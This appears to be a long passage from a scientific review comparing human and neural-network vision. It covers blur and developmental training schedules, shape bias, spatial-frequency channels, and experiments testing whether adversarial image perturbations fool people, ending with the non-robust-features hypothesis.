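Children born with dense cataracts often have lasting difficulty recognising faces, even after surgery. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning about faces. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed instead that surgery gives these children sharp vision too suddenly. Normal infants can't see fine detail, so they may learn to combine information across larger areas, which helps them perceive the layout of a face.

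To test whether this was plausible, Vogelsang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on blurry and sharp images of faces in several orders. *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (National Eye Institute, 2018), published by the institute that funded the work, describes the results. The network did best with blurry images followed by sharp ones, worse with the reverse order, and worst with sharp images only. Early blur also enlarged the network's receptive fields, the areas of the image to which its individual units respond, and they stayed large after the images became sharp.

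Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019) dispute the interpretation in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*. They repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and the same data. They trained one network for 250 passes through heavily blurred faces and then 250 through sharp ones. It beat a network trained only on sharp faces when they combined the scores across all levels of blur in the test images, but not on sharp test images alone.

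They then added a network that trained on a mix of blurred and sharp faces from the start, and it did better than the one that started with blur. A network given 250 passes of blur before 500 mixed passes even did worse than one given only the 500 mixed passes. The original advantage thus seems to have come from including blurred images rather than from showing them first. The larger receptive fields didn't help either, since the features learned from sharp images worked better for recognising new faces and indoor scenes.

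In 2021, Jang and Tong found that training networks on blurred images before sharp ones affects face and object recognition differently. They reduced the blur in five stages while training one network to identify 395 celebrities and another to name 1,000 kinds of object. At the end, the face network could still recognise blurred faces, but the object network had lost its ability to recognise blurred objects as it learned to use finer detail. Jang and Tong concluded that blurry vision in infancy cannot by itself explain how adults recognise blurred objects. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, by Avberšek and colleagues, reports a similar result. Their networks kept the benefits of early blur only if some blurred images stayed in the training.

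### Blur throughout training

People continue to experience blur as adults, so a mixture of blurred and sharp images is arguably the better imitation of human experience. In their 2024 study, Jang and Tong trained eight convolutional networks in three ways:

- on clear images only;
- on a "weak-blur" mixture, in which 69.4 percent of images were clear and most of the rest slightly blurred;
- on a "strong-blur" mixture, in which a fifth of the images were clear and the rest had one of four levels of blur, equally often.

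The weak-blur mixture is based on recordings of where people looked, and how far away things were, during everyday tasks such as making a sandwich. The strong-blur mixture imitates the loss of resolution away from the centre of gaze, but more loosely, because it blurs the whole picture evenly.

Blur training significantly improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of degradation. The strong-blur networks were much better on blur and on every kind of pixel noise, though they had not been trained on noise. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, training on one kind of noise hardly helped with another. Jang and Tong think the main reason for the improvement is that the networks came to rely on lower spatial frequencies, which pixel noise disturbs less. Strong blur did not help with fog, snow, frost or reduced contrast.

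The strong-blur networks also classified images by shape rather than texture more than 60 percent of the time, much closer to people but still well below them. The weak-blur networks moved only slightly towards shape. Blur training also gave modest protection against adversarial perturbations. Under one type of attack, average accuracy was 4.5 percent for the standard networks and 12.0 percent for the strong-blur ones.

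Jang and Tong then tested networks on the 17 sets of altered pictures from the 2021 comparison of people and networks. Blur training made the networks more accurate and their errors more consistent with people's. Part of the rise in consistency may follow from the rise in accuracy. But blur-trained networks also better predicted activity in the early visual areas of human and monkey brains, which is separate evidence that they had become more human-like.

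Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) got a more limited result in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*. They trained a small network, AlexNet, on 16 categories, with half of the images blurred by a fixed amount, and compared it with 170 people online. The network became about as good as people at recognising blurred objects. It remained worse than people on images containing only a narrow band of frequencies, and its shape bias rose only a little.

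They also covered alternate tiles of each picture with grey squares, which hides many details but leaves the overall layout visible. Earlier research had found that people lose little accuracy on such pictures. The networks lost a lot of accuracy, and blur training did not help. The two studies may disagree about shape because Jang and Tong used several levels of blur and about 30 times as many training images. In both studies, blur training alone left networks with a weaker preference for shape than people have.

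### Front ends modelled on the eye and the brain

Some researchers train networks on images that imitate the difference between central and peripheral vision. *Human peripheral blur is optimal for object recognition* (2018) reports on six networks, one trained on sharp photographs and five on photographs that grew blurrier with distance from the object, each at a different rate. The network trained with blur that matched human vision was the most accurate, at 52.1 percent on 1,000 categories. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Shah and Raj reduced sharpness and colour with distance from a chosen point. Networks trained on these images were up to 25 percent more accurate on perturbed images than networks trained on the originals.

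In a small experiment, Jang and Tong (2024) separated the effect of the input from the effect of training. They trained AlexNet on a mixture of clear images and images with blurred edges, then tested it without the blur. The network was still more robust and relied more on shape than one trained only on clear images. Since both networks received the same test images, the benefit must have come from what the first one had learned.

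Another approach imitates the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes a family of networks called VOneNets. Their first stage starts with filters that respond to stripes of particular widths and orientations, in proportions that match measurements of real V1 neurons. It then applies simple models of two types of V1 cell and adds random noise, as neurons do. Training never changes the filters, and the later layers are those of an ordinary convolutional network.

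A survey, *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), calls the resulting improvement in adversarial robustness remarkable. The details of the filters seem to matter, since *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) concludes that such a front end must resemble real V1 neurons to be useful. But a fixed front end operates during both training and testing. It changes the signal that the later layers receive and therefore what they learn, so comparing the network with an ordinary one can't separate the two effects.

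### The spatial frequencies that people and networks use

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured which spatial frequencies people and networks rely on to recognise objects. They used critical band masking, which adds noise to images in one frequency range at a time. The noise disrupts recognition only when it falls in a range the observer relies on.

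Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted 1,100 grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 categories. The noise added to the photographs had one of four strengths and fell within one of seven frequency bands. For each band, the researchers found how much noise lowered accuracy to 50 percent. They then fitted a bell curve to the results and took its width at half its height, in octaves, as the width of the observer's "channel". An octave is a doubling of frequency, such as from 30 to 60 cycles per image.

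The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. This is similar to the channel people use to recognise letters. The network channels ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98, so their highest frequencies were between about 5 and 63 times their lowest. Networks are therefore vulnerable to both coarse and fine noise that people can ignore.

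The difference between the human and network channels looks more like a difference in features than in input. The human visual system has filters for many different frequencies, so the signal contains more than the one octave that people use to recognise objects. Blur in the eye might remove some of the finest noise, but it would not remove coarse noise. VOneNet, one of the 76 networks, has early filters modelled on the brain, but its channel was also more than twice as wide as the human one, so such filters are not enough to make the channel human-like.

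The exact widths are less certain than the overall difference. The noise bands were an octave wide, so a one-octave channel is hard to measure precisely, and each combination of band and strength had only about 30 images.

Across all the networks, those with narrower channels tended to have more shape bias, and channel width accounted for 29 percent of the variation in shape bias. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing the channel might make networks more robust. But in their own experiments, more adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, made networks more resistant to attack while widening their channels further.

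Jang and Tong's blur training also made networks more robust while broadening the range of frequencies to which individual units responded. This range is a different measurement from the width of a whole network's channel, but the result is another reason to doubt that a narrow range makes vision robust.

### A fuller imitation of development

Shape bias is still low in many networks. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) reports scores between 10.5 and 43.0 percent for ten convolutional networks, and *ODF-Net* (2026) describes standard convolutional networks as often strongly biased towards texture. The highest scores come from the training schedule in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025).

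Lu and colleagues collected measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 and altered the training images to match. In one version, each pass through the images stood for two months of life. The schedule had three parts. The first was blur, with a width in pixels of

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100x)

where w is the width of the image and x is the acuity written as a fraction. For a newborn's 20/400 and an image 224 pixels wide, σ is about 6 pixels. The second was colour, which the program faded in gradually from grey. The third was contrast sensitivity, the ability to detect faint differences between light and dark. To imitate its slow growth, the program split each image into its spatial frequencies and deleted those too weak for a person of that age to detect.

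All the test images were sharp and in full colour. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a shape bias of 34 percent. The version of the schedule that most favoured shape raised this to 90 percent, about the level of a four-year-old. A milder version raised it to 70 percent and also made the network slightly more accurate on normal photographs, at 65.0 percent against 63.0 with ordinary training.

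To find out which part of the schedule mattered, the researchers trained networks with different combinations.

| What developed during training | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary images) | 34 |
| Acuity | 41 |
| Acuity and colour | 44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 73 |
| All three | 85 |

Contrast sensitivity had by far the largest effect, although most earlier research had focused on blur. Lu and colleagues explain that the strongest low frequencies in an image carry the overall structure of objects, while weak ones add little beyond uniform texture. Contrast sensitivity also contributed most to robustness. Under severe noise, blur and weather effects, the network trained with the full schedule was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one. In Jang and Tong's experiment, blur training alone had not helped with weather.

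Shape bias was lower when the researchers shuffled the order of the stages. This doesn't directly contradict Katzhendler and Weinshall, who measured accuracy on faces, not shape preference. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) also reports greater robustness in networks that learned from videos with infant-like colour, sharpness and continuity over time.

The size of the effect should be treated with caution. Lu and colleagues chose their settings after comparing the shape bias and accuracy that many combinations produced, and several results, including those in the table, come from one trained network per condition. But the same settings also raised shape bias on two other sets of training images and in eight other network designs, without further adjustment.

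Lu and colleagues also tested networks on scenes whose parts together form a hidden shape and whose background is a misleading clue. The shape-favouring network identified 36.2 percent of the shapes, compared with 8.7 percent for ordinary training. Three general-purpose models did worse than the shape-favouring network, even when told to look for the shape: Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 21.2 percent, GPT-4o 15.2 and Llama 4 Scout 12.5. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence about the general-purpose models of late 2026. A network trained on restyled photographs scored only 14.3 percent despite its high shape bias, so a preference for shape on cue-conflict images does not ensure that a network can find shapes in other kinds of images.

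### Inferring causes from retrained networks

Training on blurred images changes the features a network learns. In the clearest of these experiments, the retrained and ordinary networks were tested on the same images, so a more human-like input at test time cannot explain why the retrained network did better, and the results do not establish that networks fail because they receive a different input from people. They show that the ordinary network was brittle, even if its training explains why.

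To isolate the effect of the input signal, researchers would need to test an ordinary network and a blur-trained one, each with and without a blurring filter at test time. In an invented example, the ordinary network recognises 40 percent of noisy images without the filter and 55 percent with it, while the blur-trained network recognises 70 percent without it. The filter would then account for 15 points, and training could add 30 points without the filter. The 15 points might understate the filter's effect, because the ordinary network had not been trained on blurred images.

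A training method can make networks more human-like without matching how human vision developed. Training on restyled photographs raised networks' shape bias to 81 percent, but people don't learn to see from such images. Blur is a better candidate because everyone experiences it. However, the evidence from children with cataracts is weaker than it first appears, because before surgery they missed nearly all detailed vision as well as the period of mild blur. Their difficulty with faces therefore also fits the critical-period explanation.

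When training fails to close a gap, the cause could be the network's architecture, the rest of its training data or its objective, meaning what the training rewards. Yoshihara and colleagues' network may have failed on the partly covered pictures because AlexNet is a limited design, because 40,517 still photographs are a poor substitute for years of moving scenes, or because naming objects doesn't require attention to their layout. For shape preference, Lu and colleagues' schedule worked in both convolutional networks and transformers, and with training methods that use no labels, so neither the architecture nor the objective seems to be the main obstacle.

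Their success also shows that the failure of one method is weak evidence against training in general. Blur alone had repeatedly fallen short of producing human shape preference, but a change in contrast had a much larger effect. A different kind of training may likewise narrow networks' spatial-frequency channels. All 76 networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested had channels much wider than the human one, despite their varied designs and training, but those tests came two years before Lu and colleagues published their schedule.

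## Testing people under the conditions networks face

Researchers can also make a comparison fairer by giving people some of the limits that networks have. In most comparisons, people can describe a picture in any words they like, and nobody has searched for their weak points. An adversarial perturbation comes from a long search for changes that defeat a network, whereas experimenters who add noise or blur don't tailor it to any observer.

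### Choosing from a network's labels

Fooling images are patterns that mean nothing to people but that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Some are regular shapes and colours, such as a golden blob that AlexNet labels "bagel". Others look like coloured television static. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people would choose the same labels from a list. In the first of eight online experiments, about 200 people saw 48 fooling images, each with AlexNet's label and one taken at random from another image. They guessed which label the machine had given and were right 74 percent of the time.

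In harder versions, people chose between AlexNet's top two labels, or among all 48. One experiment didn't mention a machine and just asked "What is this?" Others used altered digits, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and 3D models with misleading textures. In every experiment, more than 80 percent of people agreed with the network more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how networks misclassify images.

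Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that this way of counting hides how weak the agreement is. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing produces one match on average, so a person with two matches counted as agreeing with the network despite disagreeing with it on 46 images. Half of the people with exactly one match also counted, so about 45 percent of people guessing at random would have counted as agreeing. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement from the original data.

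| Task | Chance agreement (%) | Average agreement (%) | People above chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 50 | 74.2 | 98 |
| Network's first or second choice | 50 | 61.6 | 91 |
| 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 2.1 | 10.1 | 88 |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1 | 10.0 | 90 |
| Matching a word to one of eight static images | 12.5 | 29.0 | 81 |
| Altered digits | 11.1 | 16.0 | 89 |
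| Photographs with a noisy patch | 50 | 73.5 | 87 |
| Textured 3D models | 50 | 59.6 | 83 |

The last two columns measure different things. Agreement above chance was widespread, but when people had 48 labels to choose from, they disagreed with the network nine times out of ten. None of the 335 people in those two experiments agreed with it on as many as half of the images.

Much of the agreement also came from a few images. One that the network labelled "chain-link fence" looked like one, while agreement on 21 of the 48 images was at or below chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial clues, such as colour, to rule out labels. They showed 200 people ten of the images with four labels each. When the three alternatives to the network's label were random, people agreed with the network 49.8 percent of the time. In another condition, the alternatives also suited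 the image. For an orange curve that the network had called a volcano, they were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement then fell to 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected by chance.

The experimenters chose these alternatives by eye because they were tempting, which made low agreement likely. But the network also had them among its 1,000 options and still assigned more than 99 percent confidence to "volcano", so a lack of suitable labels cannot explain its output.

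The confidence figure itself is less impressive than it sounds. A classifier usually turns its scores s into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

If there are only two labels and one leads by 5 points, the formula gives it a probability of 99.3 percent. Halving the scores would lower that probability to 92.4 percent without changing the ranking. Zhou and Firestone point out that applying a similar formula to people's votes could make a group look highly confident too.

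Agreement also depends on how the images are made. Dujmović and colleagues generated new static-like images to fool the networks AlexNet and ResNet-18. They then asked people to pick which of three images matched a word. People did no better than chance overall, and not significantly better than chance on any single image.

Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people will usually see a resemblance to the target if an attack is visible and fools many accurate systems. Dujmović and colleagues tested people on 20 images that had fooled at least nine of ten networks. People agreed with the networks above chance when the alternative labels were random, which supports the conjecture. When the alternatives were tempting, agreement fell below chance. In that condition, two networks gave the same label more than 90 percent of the time, while a network and a person did so about 10 percent of the time.

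Zhou and Firestone suggest that poor eyesight might explain why people can't make sense of some of these patterns. Dujmović and colleagues doubt this is the main reason, because the same algorithm produced some images people could decipher and others they couldn't. Other attacks change only an object's colour or pose, which people see well.

A fixed list of labels explains why a network gives a meaningless pattern the name of an object. Zhou and Firestone compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one, a distinction that a standard classifier can't express. But the list doesn't explain why the network strongly prefers one name when people think others fit equally well, so people and networks probably use different features.

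These experiments provide little evidence about whether people are brittle. A fooling image has no correct label on the list, so a person who picks "bagel" is not failing at something they could do with another version of the image.

### Why random noise is a weak test

To find out whether people are brittle, researchers need to start with a recognisable picture and look for changes that stop people recognising it. People's good performance under random noise doesn't rule out such changes, because random noise spreads its effect over all of an image's colour values, while an attack can concentrate on the direction that most affects recognition.

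Suppose that the boundary between two of an observer's answers is flat and lies a distance d from a given image. Noise with a standard deviation of σ in every colour value pushes the image across the boundary with probability

P(error) = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1 percent means that d is about 2.33σ. The total length of the noise is much greater, about σ√n for n colour values. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of about 388σ. The shortest change that causes an error is therefore about 170 times smaller than random noise that causes one only 1 percent of the time.

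Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, cite a more general argument by Ford and colleagues that if a classifier, human or machine, makes some errors under ordinary noise, it will also have adversarial examples. The factor of 170 does not apply to people, because real boundaries may curve and the eye discards many of the possible changes. The argument still gives us reason to expect that people have weak points, though not necessarily the same ones as networks.

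To attack a network, a program calculates how each pixel affects the network's score for each label, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that pushes the network toward an error, and repeats. Nobody can make this calculation for a brain, so researchers compute perturbations on networks and test whether they also fool people. If a perturbation doesn't fool people, they may be robust, or they may be vulnerable to different changes than the network is.

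### Perturbed images at a glance

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) ran the first major experiment of this kind in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They put a model of the retina, which blurred each image more towards its edges, in front of ten networks. They then computed perturbations to make the networks mistake, for example, a cat for a dog or a spider for a snake. The perturbations changed each colour value by at most 32 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. People can notice changes this large, but with plenty of time they generally still recognise the original object.

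Thirty-eight people saw the images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of noise patterns, and chose between the two categories. For comparison, the researchers flipped some perturbations upside down before adding them, which kept the amount of change the same but stopped it from lining up with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two networks outside the original ten on fewer than 1.5 percent of images, while the unflipped ones fooled those networks 57 to 89 percent of the time.

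People made more errors with the unflipped perturbations. Most participants took part in more than one of the three tasks (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage), which gave 91 individual comparisons. Accuracy was lower with the unflipped version in 61 of them.

In another condition, neither available answer was right. The researchers might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog", by up to 40 levels, and then have people choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the target more than half the time in all three tasks. The perturbations therefore pushed people towards a particular answer, rather than only making the pictures harder to see.

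The effect on accuracy was small. Dujmović and colleagues note that people lost less than 10 percentage points compared with unaltered images. Veerabadran and colleagues, who include many of the 2018 study's researchers, report a brief-viewing experiment with the same design and participant numbers as that study for every task. It is probably the same data, so it shouldn't count as a replication. In their analysis, people made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than with the flipped version.

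Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why unlimited time seems to protect people. Feedback from later stages of processing in the brain may help correct the first impression. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that cannot be found using networks without such feedback.

However, the evidence that more viewing time removes the effect is limited. The 2018 paper relies mainly on readers looking at the images for themselves, plus an email survey of 13 participants about one picture of a spider. Veerabadran and colleagues later gave the cat and dog task to 50 people with unlimited time, who made errors on 13.5 percent of the perturbed images and 8.9 percent of the controls. This gap of 4.6 percentage points is within the range for brief viewing, although the two groups consisted of different people. The researchers suggest that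 the perturbations may have hidden important parts of the animals.

It is also unclear how much the model retina contributed. Firestone uses this experiment to illustrate the first of the three rules for fair comparison, which is to limit machines like humans. But Elsayed and colleagues did not test people on perturbations computed without the retina. Their evidence for its importance is a single picture of a cat, which looked less like a dog when they left the retina out.

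### Subtle changes and unlimited time

In their other experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used changes of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, which are closer to those in ordinary attacks on networks. People looked at two versions of the same photograph for as long as they wanted. They might see two versions of an omelette and have to say which looked more like a cat. The omelette is equally obvious in both, so any consistent preference must come from the perturbations.

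About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, which asked them to compare two versions of a photograph. In one, the researchers perturbed a photograph of a cat to make one version more cat-like to a network and the other less. In another, they added a perturbation to one version and its mirror image to the other. In the third, they perturbed one version towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", then asked some questions about cats and some about trucks. People's answers depended on the question, so they were not simply choosing the clearer picture. Averaged over all four perturbation sizes, people chose the version the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

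Even the smallest perturbations had a measurable effect. When colour values changed by at most 2 levels, people in the third experiment chose in line with the perturbation on 52 percent of trials. A network that had not helped to compute it did so 85.3 percent of the time. A simple model makes these figures easier to compare. If the perturbation decides a share s of the choices and the rest are random, then

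agreement = s + (1 − s)/2

Under this model, the perturbation determined about 4 percent of people's choices and 71 percent of the network's. Inattention would lower the human figure, but it probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

People made relatively few errors when they had to name a single perturbed image, even when the change was as large as 16 levels. The experiments therefore show that people are slightly sensitive to these perturbations. They also show that at least some of the change gets through the eye and influences judgement, so differences in input cannot fully explain why the perturbations affect networks so much more.

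The kind of network used to compute a perturbation also affects how people judge it. In a direct comparison, people more often judged a perturbation from a vision transformer to look like the target than one from a convolutional network. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges, and the transformer relied slightly more on shape when classifying images. A network that uses more human-like features may better predict which perturbations influence people.

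### Perturbations from networks trained to resist attack

Networks with adversarial training provide much better guides. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks with this training to compute changes to photographs of animals. They measured the size of a change as

‖δ‖ = √(Σ δ_i²)

where δ_i is the change to one colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. On this measure, two typical photographs are about 130 apart, and random changes of up to about 30 don't disturb human recognition. A change of size 30, spread evenly over the image, would alter each colour value by about 20 of the usual 255 levels.

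The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose from nine kinds of animal. About 90 percent of their answers no longer matched the original photograph when the researchers used changes of size 30 designed only to prevent the right answer. When the changes were aimed at a specific wrong answer, people chose it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. These figures are corrected for careless answers. Changes of the same size computed from an ordinary network had very little effect on people. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal did not get people to choose it either.

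The method was almost as effective on photographs from the internet and social media, where people gave the target answer 55 percent of the time. Results changed little between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect does not depend on a very short glimpse, although 800 milliseconds is still a limited viewing time.

Gaziv and colleagues also tested a second robust network, which had not guided the search, to compare people with networks fairly. It typically took about twice as large a change to disrupt people as to disrupt this network to the same degree. An ordinary network was far more sensitive than either people or the second robust network.

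Whether these human answers are mistakes is debatable. If a program has drawn a cat's ears and fur onto a photograph of a dog, "cat" may be a reasonable description. Some changes ought to alter the answer, as Hornischer's example of the handwritten digits illustrated. To show that people are brittle here, researchers would need evidence that the altered picture still contains enough information to identify the dog. They would have it if people could identify the dog with unlimited time, or if a network could learn to do so from other altered pictures. The network's success would be weaker evidence, since it could learn to recognise traces of the perturbation and infer the original animal from them.

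The comparison with random noise shows that people's robustness depends strongly on the direction of a change, which experiments using only noise and blur do not reveal. A random change of size 30 leaves their answers the same, but a carefully chosen change of the same size alters most of them.

Robust networks share some weak points with people, but they still categorize images differently. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust networks disagreed. One network might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people each chose between the two labels for 168 pictures, with no time limit. Each of the four networks used to find these disagreements agreed with people about half the time, even on pictures where everyone gave the same answer.

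The average for those four networks had to be 50 percent, because a person choosing between two opposing answers always agrees with exactly one network. One network could still have agreed with people much more often than the others, but none did. A fairer comparison uses seventeen other robust networks that were not used in the search. They agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Some of this gap may be because the pictures came from a search for disagreements between networks of a similar kind.

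### The smallest recognisable crop

Researchers can also search for the point at which a picture becomes too small or too coarse to recognise. *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision* (Ullman, Assif and colleagues, 2016) reports minimal images, which are small crops that people can recognise until they are reduced slightly further. For instance, people may recognise an aeroplane from a patch that shows its cockpit and a wheel, but not from a slightly smaller one.

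Ullman and colleagues called the fall in recognition between the two crops the recognition gap. It averaged 0.71 for people, equivalent to a fall from 80 percent of people recognising one crop to 9 percent recognising the next. It was only 0.14 for the networks and other computer models they tested. They concluded that people use features and processes critical for recognition that these models lack.

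Funke and colleagues noticed that the crops had come from a search for the limits of human recognition. They ran a similar search with a network called BagNet-33, which can classify very small patches. They started with a whole picture, tried several slightly smaller or coarser versions and kept the one the network recognised best. They repeated this until every further reduction took the probability of the right label below 50 percent. The network's average recognition gap was 0.99 on the original pictures.

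This estimate was conservative in one respect, because Funke and colleagues compared each minimal image with the reduced version the network recognised best, while Ullman and colleagues had used the one people recognised worst. The result shows that networks can also lose recognition suddenly, and that the original difference depended at least partly on whether the experimenters used people's minimal crops or a network's. However, the figures of 0.14 and 0.99 come from different models as well as different crops.

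The network's larger gap doesn't mean that it is more fragile than people. The human figure averages the responses of many people, who might each stop recognizing the object at a slightly different crop, which would make the average fall less steeply. The network's figure comes from softmax probabilities, which are often close to 0 or 1. For one picture of glasses, the probability dropped from 0.9999 to 0.0002.

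A 2019 study by Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix found the reverse of Ullman and colleagues' result. They searched for small crops that were fragile for a network, and people had only a small recognition gap on them. So people and networks can both depend on small details, but usually on different ones.

A small crop may remove information that any observer would need, so sudden failure after one is not necessarily brittleness. The small gap on the human crops doesn't show whether the networks are brittle, because a network that recognises neither crop also has a small gap.

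### How large a change each observer needs

The table compares how perturbations affect people and networks. Perturbation sizes are in levels out of 255. The first row uses accuracies that Reznik and colleagues list for their four main networks.

| Observer | Perturbation | Viewing time | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to resist attack | Up to 4 levels, computed from their own weights | Not applicable | Accuracy falls by 17 to 29 points |
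| Network choosing between two versions of a picture | Up to 2 levels, computed on other networks | Not applicable | 85.3% of choices follow the perturbation (chance is 50%) |
| People on the same kind of choice | Up to 2 levels, computed on networks | Unlimited | 52% of choices follow the perturbation |
| Two networks outside the search | Up to 32 or 40 levels, computed on other networks | Not applicable | The attack succeeds 57 to 89% of the time |
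| People naming objects | Up to 32 levels, computed on networks | 63 or 71 ms | Errors rise by 4 to 9 points over the flipped control |
| People naming cats and dogs | Up to 32 levels, computed on networks | Unlimited | Errors are 13.5%, against 8.9% for the control |
| People naming animals | About 20 levels on average, computed on a robust network | 200 ms | About 90% of answers no longer match the original |

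The comparisons are fairest when the researchers computed the perturbation without access to the person or network they tested. In both comparisons that used ordinary networks as guides, the perturbations affected networks much more than people. The gap shrank to a factor of about two when the guide and the tested network were both robust.

Attacks that use a network's own weights have no human equivalent. The four networks in the first row had all been trained against such attacks, but they still lost 17 to 29 points of accuracy when colour values changed by at most 4 levels. People made relatively few errors on single images with changes of up to 16 levels. However, those changes came from a search on networks, and a search on people might have found more harmful ones.

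People are therefore fragile in a limited sense. Small perturbations bias their judgements slightly, even when they have unlimited time, but seldom change what they say they see. Moderate, visible changes in the right direction can redirect most of their answers, though the new answers may reasonably describe what the altered picture shows. Neither result matches the typical failure of ordinary networks, which give a completely different label after a change that leaves the object obvious to people. The clearest resemblance is that networks can predict some of the directions of change people are sensitive to, and robust networks predict them best.

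People may have worse weak points than any experiment has revealed. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each brain could have its own adversarial vulnerabilities, which nobody notices because it is so hard to target one person. Their own search method would be difficult to run on people. It needs only an observer's responses, not access to its weights, but it tries 22 pictures per round for up to 500 rounds. At three seconds per picture, a full search would take more than nine hours. The method also relies on exact probabilities for each label, which people cannot report.

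## Whether adversarial perturbations exploit real features that people cannot see

When a tiny perturbation changes a network's answer from "cat" to "deer", the perturbation may be noise that triggers a flaw in that network. It may instead contain a faint pattern that accompanies deer in ordinary photographs but that people miss. Or the network may be responding to a processing artefact, a systematic pattern that its own calculations create from the image, much as a camera creates lens flare.

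The wrong answer is a malfunction if noise causes it, but it looks less absurd if the pattern is real, because the network has then learned something about photographs of deer that people have not.

### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real patterns are responsible for much of the problem. They define a feature as any number f(x) that can be calculated from an image x, scaled so that its average is zero. If the two possible labels are y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when it tends to have the same sign as the label:

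E[y · f(x)] > 0

Here E is the average over all images. The feature is robust if it stays useful after an adversary adds the most damaging perturbation δ from a permitted set:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. An invented example shows how a pattern can be both reliable and easy to reverse. Suppose an image has 3,000 pixel values, each averaging 0.03 for one category and −0.03 for the other, with random variation of standard deviation 1. A single pixel is a weak clue to the category. But the sum of all 3,000 averages 90 or −90, with a standard deviation of about 55, so its sign gives the right label 95 percent of the time. If an adversary shifts every pixel by just 0.06 in the wrong direction, the same rule is right only 5 percent of the time.

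*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) constructs a useful but non-robust feature from real photographs of trucks and frogs by adding up many patterns that are each weak and fragile. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so it does not favor features people recognize, such as ears and tails, over such a sum.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To test whether networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then took each training photograph, chose a new label for it, computed a perturbation that made the network give that label, and saved the perturbed photograph under the new label. Spread evenly over a photograph, each perturbation would change every colour value by only about 2 levels out of 255. To a person, the new collection looks like ordinary photographs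 with the wrong labels.

The researchers trained a second network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment with nine animal categories from ImageNet.

| Training images for the second network | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs (%) | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet animals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
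| Perturbed photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed photographs, each category always given the same wrong label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to compare with guessing because more than half of the original labels in those nine categories are breeds of dog.

The version with fixed wrong labels is the stricter test. Every cat might be labeled "deer", for example, and every dog "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call ordinary cats deer and score close to zero. The second network scored 43.7 percent, so it must have learned largely from the perturbations. Because it earned that score on unaltered photographs, the perturbations must have contained more than noise peculiar to the first network.

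The result also helps explain why a perturbation computed on one network often fools others. If several networks learn the same real patterns from similar photographs, one perturbation can reverse those patterns for all of them. Ilyas and colleagues found that network designs that learned more from the mislabelled collection were also easier to fool with perturbations from the original network. The LessWrong essay *ironing out the squiggles* points out that it would be strange for one perturbation to fool several networks if adversarial examples were like bugs in a hastily written program, since different programs are unlikely to share a bug.

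### Whether the first network's knowledge leaked through the labels

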